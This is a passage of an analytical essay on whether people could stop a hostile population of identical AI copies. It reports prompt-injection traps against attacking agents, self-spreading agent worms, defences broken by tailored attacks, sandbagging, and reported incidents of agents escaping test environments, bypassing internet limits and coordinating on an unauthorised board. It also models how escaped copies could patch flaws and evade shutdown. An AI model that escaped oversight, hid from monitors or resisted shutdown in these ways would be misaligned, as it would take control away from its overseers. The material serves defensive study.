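Defenders already exploit this weakness. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a program that adds fake services with obvious security flaws to the computer it protects. When an AI agent breaks into one, Mantis replies with an instruction that a human operator would not see. It waits until then because only an intruder is likely to get that far, and because an agent that seems to be succeeding is easier to steer. The instruction either sends the agent into an endless tree of fake folders or leads it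 to give the defender control of the attacker's machine.

In tests with three attacking agents, Mantis succeeded in about 95 percent of runs, and the attackers reached the real target in fewer than 3 percent. Without Mantis, the attackers succeeded in 60 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the agent and the target. The targets were deliberately very easy, so that attacks would not fail simply because the attacker was incompetent. The main models tested, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now far behind the best. Pasquini and colleagues expected attackers to adapt by telling their agents to avoid known decoys, filtering out known phrases, or running the agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where its mistakes cannot harm the rest of the machine.

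In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) showed that a malicious web server could use its replies to take over CAI, an AI security tool. They then added several layers of protection. In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) still tricked CAI with a different attack, a decoy whose replies adapt to the agent's earlier requests. The decoy eventually asks for the agent's API key, the password to the AI service it runs on, as if the key were part of the break-in. CAI tells its model to check replies for malicious content, but the model handed over the key in five of six runs.

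Across 48 runs with eight agents, AgentTrap obtained a key nine times, always from CAI or one other agent. Claude models identified the request as an attempt to steal a key and refused. Another agent, Strix, ran its tools in a sandbox that had no access to the key, so it could not have given the key away. With the trap in place, attackers still reached the real target in 38 runs, compared with 46 without it.

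This reduction was small partly because the real weakness remained within reach, so an agent could ignore the decoy. In *Optional Traps* (2026), for example, a small model skipped every decoy and reached the real target in six requests. The study ran only one session of each kind, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) made the trap harder to avoid in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*. Before any attack, an AI reads the code of the application it is protecting and plans decoys to suit that application. Once a visitor uses a decoy or otherwise reveals itself as an attacker, the system sends all the visitor's later requests to an isolated duplicate of the application. The attacking agent can continue its attack, and even succeed, without reaching the real application.

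| Defence | Attacker | Reached the real target without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mantis (Pasquini and colleagues) | Three agents, older models | 60 to 100% | Under 3% |
| AgentTrap (Wang and colleagues) | Eight agents, four recent models | 96% | 79% |
| Isolated duplicate (Roh and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 of 40 tasks | 5 of 40 |
| Isolated duplicate, same tasks | ARTEX | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
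| Isolated duplicate, new tasks | ARTEX | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

ARTEX is a program that runs teams of attacking agents, and criminals and spies were using it within weeks of its release. Its attack worked on the duplicate in about half of its runs against the defended applications. On 30 of 120 tasks, it reported a planted fake secret as genuine, and in five of those cases it called something else a decoy in the same report. Such a false belief would also mislead anyone who relied on the agent's report.

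The results for ARTEX are stronger evidence than those for Claude Opus 4.8, because Roh and colleagues designed the defence using that model and those tasks. But nine of ARTEX's 40 defended runs on the first set were invalid. The experiment also treated all of an attacker's requests as coming from one visitor, but an attacker that changed its identity would start again with a clean record. Thousands of copies could divide an attack among many addresses, and a copy that recognised a trap could warn the others.

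*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes traps that help to identify which model is behind an attack. Agents can learn to recognise traps. In a test the paper cites, an attacking agent correctly identified decoy systems in 97 percent of cases when its instructions included clues, compared with 19 percent without them. Developers also increasingly train models to resist planted instructions, so the paper's traps don't give the agent false orders. Instead, a fake service might ask it to write a short explanation of a change before releasing a password, and the wording helps to identify the model. On average, the method picked the right one of 15 models 90 percent of the time. The writing still gave useful evidence when the researchers told the agents to hide their identity. People who knew which model was attacking them could then look for an input that works on its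 weights.

These traps affect only the copies that attack a protected system. Those copies may be a tiny share of the population, but they include some of the ones people would most want to stop.

### Spread from copy to copy

If copies pass an input to one another, the attacker no longer has to reach each of them. The simplest model of this comes from the study of epidemics. Let R be the number of other copies that each affected copy affects before somebody cleans it:

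R = copies it sends the input to × chance that the input works on each

If each affected copy affects two more (R = 2), the number of newly affected copies doubles each round. It reaches about a million after 20 doublings and 300 million after about eight more. Growth slows as the outbreak spreads, because more of the copies that receive the input are already affected. If R is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. On average, it then affects 1 ÷ (1 − R) copies for each one the attacker started with, which is ten copies at R = 0.9.

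The spread can stop without every copy being resistant. If R would otherwise be 4, the outbreak shrinks once more than three-quarters of the copies resist the input, provided that resistant and vulnerable copies mix evenly. A group of vulnerable copies that mostly talk to each other could still have an outbreak.

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated this kind of spread with agents running on LLaVA-1.5, a small model that can read images. In every round the agents formed random pairs, and one agent in each pair chose a picture from its memory, sent it to the other and asked a question about it. The attacker's picture had changes that people would hardly notice but that made an agent likely to choose it and to produce a particular harmful sentence.

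Let β be the chance that an affected agent passes the picture's effect to its partner when it asks the question, and γ the chance that an affected agent recovers in any round. An affected agent stays affected for 1/γ rounds on average and asks the question in half of them, so:

R = β ÷ 2γ

The attack therefore grows only if β is more than twice γ. If it grows, the affected share settles at 1 − 2γ/β. For example, with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, R is 4 and the share is 75 percent. The time this takes rises only slowly with population size. If every exchange worked and no agent recovered, the attack would need about 14 more rounds to spread through a billion agents than through a million.

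In the largest simulation, the attack affected nearly all of a million agents within 27 to 31 rounds. The paper presents this as the result of planting the picture in one agent, but according to its description of the experiment, the picture started in 1,024 agents to save computation. Starting from one agent, the number affected would have had to double ten times to reach 1,024. Smaller simulations with 256 agents did start with one, and the attack still reached nearly all of them. The picture also spread through a population split evenly between two models, although the researchers had designed it to work on both.

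The agents in *Agent Smith* did little except swap pictures with strangers, which made it easy for the attack to spread. Planted text instructions affected no agents in the same set-up. In later experiments with agents closer to those people run today, text attacks could also spread.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on OpenClaw, a program that lets people run agents with tools, long-term memory and access to chat groups. The attack gets an agent to save the attacker's instructions in a file that the agent reads every time it starts. The agent then repeats the attack on other agents it meets. In 2,250 trials on five models, the whole cycle succeeded 63 percent of the time, ranging from 40 percent for Kimi-K2.5 to 84 percent for Minimax-M2.5. Each trial allowed up to three attempts, which raised the success rate considerably. With Kimi-K2.5, only 22 percent of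 first attempts succeeded.

Instructions spread further when they were stored on a web page or in an add-on than when each agent had to rewrite them. In tests of chains up to five steps long, stored instructions stayed intact, and the average chain was more than four steps. When agents rewrote the instructions, they became vaguer and the average fell to three. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, found the same weakness and used an automated search for messages that survive summarising and rewording. Their attack spread three steps across different agent programs without any human action after the first message.

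Zhang and colleagues assume that each agent meets five others per cycle and multiply this by the success rate, which gives 2.0 to 4.2 newly affected agents per cycle. In a population of 40,000 agents, roughly the number of active OpenClaw installations, they project that 95 to 97 percent stay affected if people clean 5 percent of affected agents per cycle. If people clean half, the share settles between 37 and 58 percent. But nobody measured how many others an agent meets, and with one contact per cycle and half of the affected agents cleaned, the projected outbreak dies out. Zhang and colleagues also accept that real spread would be slower, because other messages would dilute the attack and people might notice it.

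All five models in these experiments were vulnerable despite their different weights, because the agents trusted what other agents told them. In Birman and Schneider's terms, this is closer to a trust attack than to a technology attack. The weights still affected R, since the attack worked about twice as often on the weakest model as on the strongest. If a population were all copies of one model, its R would depend on how well that model resisted such messages.

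Copies can also create their own channels. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Nobody had planted an adversarial input on the board, but one could have spread through it. Copies that coordinate closely have to exchange many messages, which raises R unless they are careful about what those messages can contain.

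### What keeps the input out

In the tests of OpenClaw, written warnings in the agents' instructions helped only somewhat. The strictest warning, which told agents never to change their own files because of a message from outside, reduced the attack's success rate from 65 to 37 percent. Blocking dangerous commands stopped the immediate damage, but the agents still saved the attack's instructions and passed them on. A sandbox reduced the success rate to zero because it discarded any changes to the agent's files at the end of the session. None of the 82 publicly available configuration files that Zhang and colleagues could analyse had the sandbox switched on. A population of AIs that expected to be attacked would probably be more careful than these users.

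Narrow message formats can also stop an attack from spreading. If copies send one another only numbers or choices from a fixed list, an attack written in ordinary sentences cannot travel through those messages. Zha and Wang propose a less drastic version, which keeps free-form summaries out of an agent's trusted memory and limits what the agent can do after it reads outside material. They report that these rules stopped every chain of attack they had demonstrated while ordinary work continued. They also prove that such an attack cannot persist if the rules hold everywhere, but the proof does not apply to channels that the rules do not cover, such as an unauthorised message board.

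Filtering out attacks can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested a filter on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, which already resisted more than 90 percent of a fixed set of attacks. The filter stopped the rest, but the model's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 89.5 to 54.4 percent. An attacker that adapted its inputs to the filter still succeeded 8.2 percent of the time. A population that filtered its messages this heavily would lose more than a third of its useful work, and an attack with an 8 percent success rate might still spread widely if each copy had many contacts.

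Different contexts slow an attack but may not stop it. Gu and colleagues gave their agents more varied conversations, and in one set of simulations this reduced the share producing the harmful sentence after 16 rounds from 91 to 81 percent, but the share still reached 98 percent by round 24. When they made the picture's changes even smaller, some outbreaks failed even though the picture kept spreading. The agents' conversations had changed, and the picture no longer made most of them produce the exact sentence. An input may therefore reach a copy without having the effect the attacker wanted.

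### Acting on what every copy runs on

None of these barriers protects a copy if someone switches off its computer. If all the copies run on one company's servers, the company can stop the running processes, cancel the accounts that start new ones and disconnect the machines. It can also use its update channel to change every copy's instructions, add a filter or replace the weights. None of this requires a flaw in the model, and it would work equally well on models with different weights, as long as the same company runs them.

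After an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would pause other training and evaluation of its most capable models and stop running them with tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). Without tools, a model can still write text, but it cannot browse the web or run programs. OpenAI could take these steps without finding an input that would make each agent stop, which an outsider would have to do.

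The owner has to know that something is wrong and be willing to act. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, the company found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents had probably been responsible. A shutdown can also be disruptive, since it stops useful copies along with harmful ones. If copies help to run the servers, they might be able to interfere with the controls or use the update channel themselves.

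Rented hardware is a less certain case. Copies could rent computers under false names, and the company that owns the computers could stop the copies only after identifying their accounts. A trap that captures an API key, as AgentTrap did, could help if the attacking agents get their model from a commercial service, because the service could use the key to find the account and close it. Such a trap would be much less useful against copies that have their own weights and hardware.

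Once copies run on hardware that people do not control, the model's original owner can no longer stop or update them. This would be true of the copies Karnofsky describes, which are spread over many hidden sites. People could still cut off electricity or network connections, but they would have to find each site first, and the copies' identical weights would not help them do that. Otherwise, they would have to reach the copies through something the copies read, such as replies from a computer they are attacking, and do enough damage before the copies warned one another.

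## Can people use a flaw before the copies repair it?

Copies that discovered an attack could block it and warn the rest, so a shared flaw would be useful to people only for a limited time. The exposure window, from the first use of the flaw until every copy has the patch, has three parts:

exposure window = time to detect the attack + time to build a patch + time to install it everywhere

People succeed if their attack does decisive damage before the copies repair the flaw. How long the attack takes depends on its goal. Getting a copy to reveal a secret plan might take seconds, whereas disconnecting the computers in a hundred buildings might take days.

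The window starts when people first use the flaw, so it does not include the time they spend searching for it. They could search for a year without giving the copies more time to respond, as long as the copies did not change or find the flaw themselves in the meantime.

### A fast attack and a slow one

Suppose people have an input that makes copies stop working, and nearly every copy reads it within the same few minutes. The few still working need an hour to work out what has happened, a day to build a patch and two hours to install it, so the copies are exposed for 27 hours. If people need 12 hours to disconnect the servers, they finish 15 hours before the patch is installed.

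Now suppose the input sits on a web page that 1 percent of the copies visit each hour, and people need to stop half the population, which would take 50 hours. After two hours, a working copy notices that others have gone silent and traces the problem to the page. It writes a filter in ten minutes, and every copy loads the filter within another five. The attack ends after two and a quarter hours, with about 2 percent of the copies stopped.

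Detection takes up almost nine-tenths of the window in the slow attack. People would therefore gain more from hiding that attack, for instance by giving the copies a false belief instead of stopping them, than from making it harder to filter.

The outcome also depends on how many copies remain to build the patch. An attack that works on 30 percent of 300 million copies leaves 210 million to study it. Even one that works on 99 percent leaves 3 million, which is probably more than enough to write a filter. If the attack stopped every copy, the flaw would stay usable until a person or some other AI fixed it.

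The longest part of the window has varied between real incidents. After CrowdStrike's faulty update, most of the time went to installing the correction. After the attack on Hugging Face, most of it went to detection, which took OpenAI a week. Detection can take much longer when the attacker wants to stay hidden. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how AI is changing the search for software flaws, cites earlier research in which attacks through secret flaws lasted 312 days on average before the flaw became public.

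### The cost of finding a flaw

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, has some of the best public figures on how much effort it takes to find a flaw. The Institute's testers look for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to answer many different requests its developer wants it to refuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to get one leading system to answer requests about biological misuse. For another system, released six months later, the same job took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

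Two systems are not enough to establish a trend, and the effort differed partly because a method that was already public worked on the first, while the second required a new one. If the effort did rise fortyfold with each system, the next would take about 280 hours and the one after that 11,200 hours, or roughly six years of one expert's work. A hundred experts could in principle put in those hours in three weeks. A government could easily afford this, although a hundred people rarely find something a hundred times as fast as one person.

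The improvement was also uneven. Jailbreaks took about five hours for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content, according to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a researcher at the Institute (Davies, 2025). Models with public weights were 15 times easier to break than those that only their developers could run. The Institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

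More capable models were not much harder to break. In data from the 2025 agent competition, differences in general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in resistance to attack. Davies attributes the progress to engineering effort rather than greater intelligence. A very capable population of copies would therefore not automatically be secure, but it could put a great deal of engineering effort into its own security.

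The Institute's figures probably understate how much work people would need to do to attack a hostile population of copies. A jailbreak gets a model to say something, which is usually the least useful effect an attack can have. The tester also controls the whole conversation, whereas an attack on working copies would have to succeed amid instructions and files the attacker had never seen. But the figures include the work of getting past a company's filters, which escaped copies might not have.

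### Searching in private

Searching for a flaw on live copies is risky because every failed attempt might alert them. In the 2026 public competition, about one attempt in 200 succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. If each attempt on a live copy had a 1 percent chance of raising an alarm, people would have a 13 percent chance of making 200 attempts unnoticed.

They could avoid this problem by testing an identical copy on a computer with no outside connection. They could try millions of inputs and restart the copy after each one, so that it never remembered earlier attempts. They could also use its weights to calculate which changes to an input would push it towards a failure. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found such calculations unreliable for language models and recommend automated trial and error with whole texts. That method needs only the copy's replies,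 but a great many of them, which a private copy can supply.

People have a clear advantage if the copies are identical, because whatever they learned from the private copy would apply to 300 million others in similar contexts. If every AI had different weights, a month spent studying one might reveal little about the next.

People would have to guess at those contexts, since the private copy would not have the working copies' files and messages. If an input worked in all of 1,000 invented situations chosen at random, they could be 95 percent confident that its true failure rate was below about 0.3 percent. In a population of 300 million, that would still leave up to 900,000 copies working. The calculation assumes that the invented situations resemble the real ones, which people might be unable to check.

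The private copy might also be out of date. A developer would normally have the weights of any model it trained, but the hostile copies might have trained themselves further since then and no longer have the flaw.

A hostile copy might pretend to fall for an input so that people would rely on an attack that did not work. Deliberately doing badly on a test is called sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute confirmed that models can sandbag when told to, but had not seen any do it unprompted. It also tested ways to detect sandbagging, including a method that examines a model's internal activity. This method worked well on small models but was less accurate on a larger one doing a more complicated task. People therefore could not be sure of detecting deception by a capable copy.

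Finally, the copy people are studying would have to stay in its test environment. If it got a message out, it could tell the other copies which weakness people were studying. Lbath and colleagues recount that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had first used a previously unknown software flaw to leave their test environment.

### Whether the flaw stays secret

People who find a flaw have to hope that the copies don't find it before they use it. Governments have long faced a similar problem with zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. A government that finds one can keep it for spying or report it to make everyone safer. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if others rarely find the same flaws and the flaws last a long time, even officials reviewing them in good faith would seldom vote to report them.

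*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon's 2017 study from the research organisation RAND, measured how long flaws last and how often outsiders find them. It covered 207 flaws, and the attacks built on them, that a private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016. Outsiders found and published 0.87 percent of the flaws the group was holding in a typical 90-day period, 5.7 percent in a typical year, and 40 percent over the whole 14 years. A flaw and its attack lasted 6.9 years on average, but a quarter lasted no more than about 18 months.

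*Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Herr, Ablon and colleagues, compares that result with another group's higher estimate, which put rediscovery at 10 to 15 percent. That group looked at 2,649 reported flaws in four widely used products and found that more than one party had discovered 10.1 percent of them. The rate ranged from 2.4 percent for the security program OpenSSL to 21.9 percent for Android. This group counted duplicate discoveries in public records, while the first followed a secret stockpile. Neither could count an enemy who found a flaw and kept quiet, and Ablon calls the overlap between rival groups a big unknown.

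In 2017, secret flaws were scarce. *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (RAND, 2017) says that the price of an attack built on one came mostly from its value and short supply, not from the labour of making it. AI has since made flaws much easier to find. Willy Tarreau, who helps maintain the Linux operating system, posted figures from its security mailing list in *Significant raise of reports* (wtarreau, 2026). About two years earlier, the list had received two or three reports a week. By March 2026 it was receiving five to ten a day, most of them correct. Each day also brought cases of different people reporting the same flaw, which he says had never happened before.

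When researchers use AI to look for flaws, several tend to find the same one at once, often on the same day, according to new Linux documentation reported in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, therefore wants people to report such flaws in public. He wrote that they are "pretty much by definition not secret", Tom's Hardware reported.

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten cheap AI models could find 95 real software flaws that the researchers' security company had discovered with its own AI. The best model found 65 of them in four attempts. The task was much easier because the researchers told each model which files to examine, and all the flaws were ones an AI had already found. Even so, an organisation that keeps a flaw in ordinary software secret can no longer assume that only a well-funded rival might find it.

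If the copies rediscovered flaws at the old rate of 5.7 percent a year, people could hold a flaw in reserve fairly safely, because it would have about a 94 percent chance of staying secret for a year. If the copies instead had an even chance of finding it each month, it would stay secret for a year in only about one case in 4,000. The true rate for flaws in a model's weights could be anywhere between these two. Weights contain no faulty line of code to notice, which should slow rediscovery, but the copies would have much more reason to look than the average programmer.

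How people search for a flaw may matter as much as how long they wait. When Simecek and colleagues gave ten models a short security briefing on each program, all ten found the same 21 flaws and missed the same 11. A flaw that people found by asking a commercial AI would probably resemble those 21, so the copies could find it too. People would do better to search in ways the copies would not try. If the commercial AI were the same model as the hostile copies, asking for its help might also reveal to the copies what people were looking for.

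Ablon advises organisations that plan to use software flaws to keep several for each program, and to count on any particular one only in the short term. The same advice would apply to flaws in the AI copies. If the copies have an 80 percent chance of finding any given flaw within a year, one flaw has a 20 percent chance of lasting the year. With ten flaws, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one lasts, provided the copies find each flaw independently of the others. The chance could be lower, because a broad repair could remove several related flaws at once.

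### How fast the copies could repair themselves

Copies that know about an attack may not need to understand the flaw to stop it. They can filter out the input, change their instructions, or stop reading the source it came from, all of which would be faster than retraining the weights.

A filter can learn to block most attacks that use a given method after defenders see a single example. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested this with six known methods of getting a model to answer forbidden requests. Defenders received one successful example of each method, and another language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations per method. The researchers used these to retrain a filter that checks requests before the main model reads them. Attacks that used the same methods became more than 240 times less successful. Altered versions that the filter had not seen, such as requests in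 Morse code instead of a simpler cipher, became more than 15 times less successful. The filter blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before.

When the filter was retrained on the original examples alone, it still let about 12 percent of attacks through. Adding the imitations cut that to about 1.3 percent. A large population of copies could produce enormous numbers of imitations.

In the earlier example, a 240-fold reduction would cut the number of copies the attack works on from 90 million to about 375,000. If people altered the attack and the reduction was only 15-fold, it would work on 6 million. Either number would be too small to stop a population of 300 million.

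The experiment was easier for the defenders than a real contest would be. Peng and colleagues prepared the altered attacks in advance, so nobody was trying to beat the new filter. They also assumed that defenders could recognise a successful attack afterwards. Copies might fail to do this if the attack exploited a blind spot they all shared.

Installing a filter could take seconds, because it might be only a few lines of text. New weights are a much larger file, but well-connected copies could still distribute them quickly. Suppose the model has a trillion weights of one byte each and the copies run on 300,000 machines. Over a connection of 100 gigabits per second, one machine can send the file to another in 80 seconds. If every machine that has the file keeps passing it on, the number of machines with it doubles every 80 seconds, and all 300,000 have it after 19 doublings, or about 25 minutes.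 Restarting the copies would add some time. A hidden site with an ordinary connection of 100 megabits per second would need about 22 hours to receive the same file.

These times are much shorter than those for ordinary software. Lbath and colleagues cite a finding that a patch can take more than six months to reach 90 percent of the machines in a business. They also find that although the number of publicly reported flaws more than doubled in 2026, the time from report to repair has not changed noticeably so far. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli and Errico (2026) argue that maintainers' capacity to review and release corrections is now the scarce resource. Most of this delay comes from people being busy or cautious, and a population of copies that managed its own machines could avoid much of it.

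Copies that install every patch within minutes are easier to harm with a false one. People could disguise an attack as an urgent correction, and the copies would then spread it themselves. Testing each patch on a few copies for some hours before the rest install it would help guard against this, but it also gives people more time to exploit the original flaw. Scattered copies that cannot easily confirm where a patch came from would need to be especially careful.

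### A patch and a cure

A patch can stop a particular attack without removing the weakness that makes it possible. A filter, for example, leaves the model's weights unchanged, so any input that gets past it can still exploit the flaw.

Nasr and colleagues tested how well patches hold up against people who know about them. They studied 12 published defences for language models, most of which had reduced attackers' success to nearly zero in their original tests. Those tests had mostly used fixed lists of old attacks. The researchers designed an attack for each defence and kept adjusting it until it worked. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences.

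| Defence | How it works | Success of tailored attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marks trusted text or repeats the user's request | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate filter | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate filter | 71% |
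| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

MetaSecAlign had let through only 2 percent of the attacks on a fixed list, but that result was almost no guide to how it would do against a determined opponent. Adding more filters did not solve the problem either. People were better attackers than automated search. In a competition with more than 500 participants, they together succeeded in every scenario, while an automated search succeeded in 69 percent of a selected subset.

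Rapid repair helps the copies, while tailored attacks help the people fighting them, and the result depends on what each side can observe about the other. Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power. In their tests of filters, the automated attack also received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. People fighting a live population of copies would not get this feedback, and their private copy would not provide it unless they also obtained the new patch. The population could therefore protect itself partly by keeping its patches secret, but secrecy alone would not be enough, because the attack on MELON succeeded 76 percent of the time without using any knowledge of how the defence worked.

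Retraining can sometimes remove a flaw, but often it only patches the model against known attacks. KataGo, for example, kept losing to new ring attacks after it was retrained. Nasr and colleagues report that training on a fixed set of attacks gives little protection against new ones. Image-recognition researchers have had more success generating new attacks throughout training, although this protects a model only against the kinds of attack they generate. Peng and colleagues proposed rapid patching because flaws had proved so hard to remove. They note that outsiders had broken even some of the best defences within hours of release.

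Ordinary software is easier to fix than an AI model because a programmer can usually find the faulty lines. Even so, a study cited by Lbath and colleagues found that about 7 percent of 4,080 security fixes did not completely remove the flaw. It is also unclear whether prolonged repair leaves few flaws to find. One study of mature software found no clear decline in flaws, but another found that the number in the OpenBSD operating system fell after years of checking. If flaws in a model's weights also show no clear decline, people could keep finding new ones for as long as they looked.

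### Can copies find their own blind spots?

If 1 percent of 300 million copies looked for weaknesses, those 3 million would outnumber the people doing the same work many times over. AI systems are already good at related tasks. Ghanem describes a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which AI systems working without human help found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in software. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had known about. The average cost was about $152 per task.

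But a tester with the same weights may miss whatever the tested copy misses. Ghanem proposes a way to measure this for software:

coincident-failure ratio = tester's miss rate on the builder's own flaws ÷ tester's miss rate on flaws from elsewhere

A ratio of 1 means the tester is no worse at noticing the builder's mistakes than anyone else's. Suppose copies miss 20 percent of the flaws that somebody else plants in a program but 60 percent of those another copy made. The ratio is then 3, and a test using planted flaws would make the copies look much better at checking their own work than they are. Ghanem also cites research finding that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

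Simecek and colleagues found that a single attempt by a model caught, on average, 68 percent of the flaws that the same model caught in four attempts, so repeating the search helped a great deal. One attempt by each of the four leading models found about 68 of the 95 flaws, only slightly more than the 65 that the best model found in four attempts. Twelve attempts split among three inexpensive models found 70 flaws for $66, while the best model's four attempts cost $128. All ten models missed some of the same flaws, most of them in programs written in C, an older and less forgiving programming language.

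Shared blind spots matter less when something other than the copies' own judgement reveals the failure. If one copy sends a strange input to another and the second stops responding, that shows the attack works, even if the first copy can't explain why. KataGo misjudged the games it lost, but its attacker could still learn from the final scores. Copies could likewise search for inputs that make them stop responding by trying a very large number of inputs and recording which ones work.

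A false belief is harder to catch because a tester with the same blind spot will record the mistaken answer as correct. Ghanem argues that ordinary software tools and mathematical proofs can provide independent checks, but only for the kinds of fault they cover. No such tool could check every judgement a copy makes about people's intentions or the reliability of a message.

If the copies tested themselves thoroughly, they would probably remove the flaws that make them stop before the flaws that mislead them. The remaining flaws would help people because a misled copy takes longer to detect than one that has stopped, but their usefulness would be limited because a copy with one false belief can still do most things competently.

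### One attack or many

If a single attack decides the contest, people have the advantage. They can choose the moment, prepare for as long as the flaw stays secret and practise on an identical copy, while the copies have no example to learn from until the attack begins. Peng and colleagues say that rapid repair may be inadequate if one failure can cause great harm, and that it works best when each failure does little damage and leaves time to respond.

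This advantage depends on an attack that works on almost every copy at once, and on people then doing something the surviving copies can't undo. People would get only one chance to learn whether their invented contexts were realistic. An attack that stopped 30 percent of the copies for a day would reveal the flaw and probably achieve nothing permanent.

When attacks are repeated, the advantage moves to the copies, because each attack gives them an example to learn from. If every attack stops the whole population until it is patched, then:

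share of time the copies are stopped = exposure window ÷ (exposure window + gap before the next attack)

If people can use each flaw for 27 hours before it is repaired, and 30 days pass before they find the next one, the copies lose less than 4 percent of their working time. If the copies learn to install a patch within 15 minutes, they lose about 0.03 percent. To keep them stopped half the time, people would have to find new flaws as fast as the copies repaired the old ones. The Go arms race suggests that finding a flaw would take much more computing than repairing it.

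People could stop the copies for longer by saving several flaws and using each one as soon as the copies had repaired the previous one. Ten flaws with a window of 27 hours each would stop the population for more than 11 days, which might be long enough to find and disconnect many hidden sites. The flaws would have to be of different kinds, because defenders in Peng and colleagues' experiment needed only one example of an attack to weaken even altered versions of it. The copies would also become harder to reach after the first attack, because they could stop reading anything people might have written.

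Repeated attacks could still slow the copies down, even if none was decisive. Heavy filtering makes a model worse at ordinary tasks, so the copies' defences might reduce their output more than the attacks would.

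## Could the copies make themselves different?

A population of copies that kept losing members to new attacks could try diversification, which means deliberately making its members different so that one flaw does not affect them all. Ordinary computers already do this in a way that takes little computation. Many attacks on software make a program jump to a place in memory where the attacker expects to find useful code. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest and her colleagues proposed giving each running program a different, random memory layout, and the major operating systems now do so. If the code could be in any of 65,000 places, an attacker who guesses will be right about once in 65,000 tries.

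Random layouts leave the programming error in place, though, and an attacker's wrong guess usually crashes the program. They therefore protect a program much better against someone who wants to control it than against someone who wants to stop it. They would do little to protect AI copies from attackers who only wanted to stop them.

Rearranging a model's weights would achieve even less. Anyone with the weights can reorder a neural network's units and their connections so that the file looks different but the model gives the same answers. An adversarial input would work just as well on the reordered model. To be safer, the copies would have to respond differently to the inputs people use against them while still doing their jobs.

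### Four ways to vary a population

The table lists four ways the copies could make themselves different, from least to most expensive. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, which usually costs far less than training a new one.

| Method | Blind spots | Adversarial inputs | Hidden triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied instructions and memory | Removes few, mainly where a copy gains missing information | Stops those that need a particular context | Leaves them in place |
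| Different input filters | Leaves them in place | Stops different attacks at different copies | Helps only if a filter catches the trigger |
| Fine-tuned variants | Removes some | Stops some | Often leaves them in place |
| Separately trained models | Removes those that do not come from shared data or a common difficulty | Stops many attacks tailored to one model | Removes them, unless the same tampered data went into each model |

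The entries for filters are inferences from how filters work. Suppose a population were divided among five filters, each of which let through one attack in ten. An attack would still reach a tenth of the copies on average, the same as if they all used one filter. But the share of attacks that reached every copy would fall from one in ten to one in 100,000 if the filters failed independently. They might not, since filters written by copies of one model could miss the same attacks. Attackers could also send each group of copies a version of the attack tailored to its filter.

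### Whether copies can choose differently

The simplest method is to tell the copies to behave differently, but language models have been bad at following this instruction. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 301 people and 16 language models twelve open-ended tasks, such as naming a city or a colour. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others had to either match or avoid matching the answer of a partner they could not communicate with. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

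| Partners | No goal | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Copies of one model were more than twice as good as people at matching each other's answers, but they also matched about seven times as often as people when the goal was to give different answers. The copies usually wrote in their reasoning that they needed an obscure answer, but two copies that reason in the same way may settle on the same obscure city.

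Raising the randomness of the models' word choices reduced matching only slightly. Ballestero and colleagues also gave the copies personas based on the human participants, with different ages, jobs and levels of education, but copies of the same model still matched far more often than people did. Two copies matched less often still, 12 percent of the time, when each listed up to 100 valid answers and then tried to pick one at random.

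The data come from November 2025, and newer models may do better. Results ranged from 11 percent for DeepSeek-R1 to 93 percent for Gemma 3, and models that reasoned step by step before answering did better. The ban on communication also made the task much harder. Copies with serial numbers could avoid all clashes by agreeing, for example, that copy 17 takes the seventeenth option on a list.

The weakness would therefore matter most for copies that had lost contact with one another. If each chose a hiding place by reasoning alone, people could ask a captured copy where it would hide and search there first. The copies could prevent this by using a source of true random numbers, but that would vary only their decisions, and they would still share every flaw in their weights.

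### Variants with a common base

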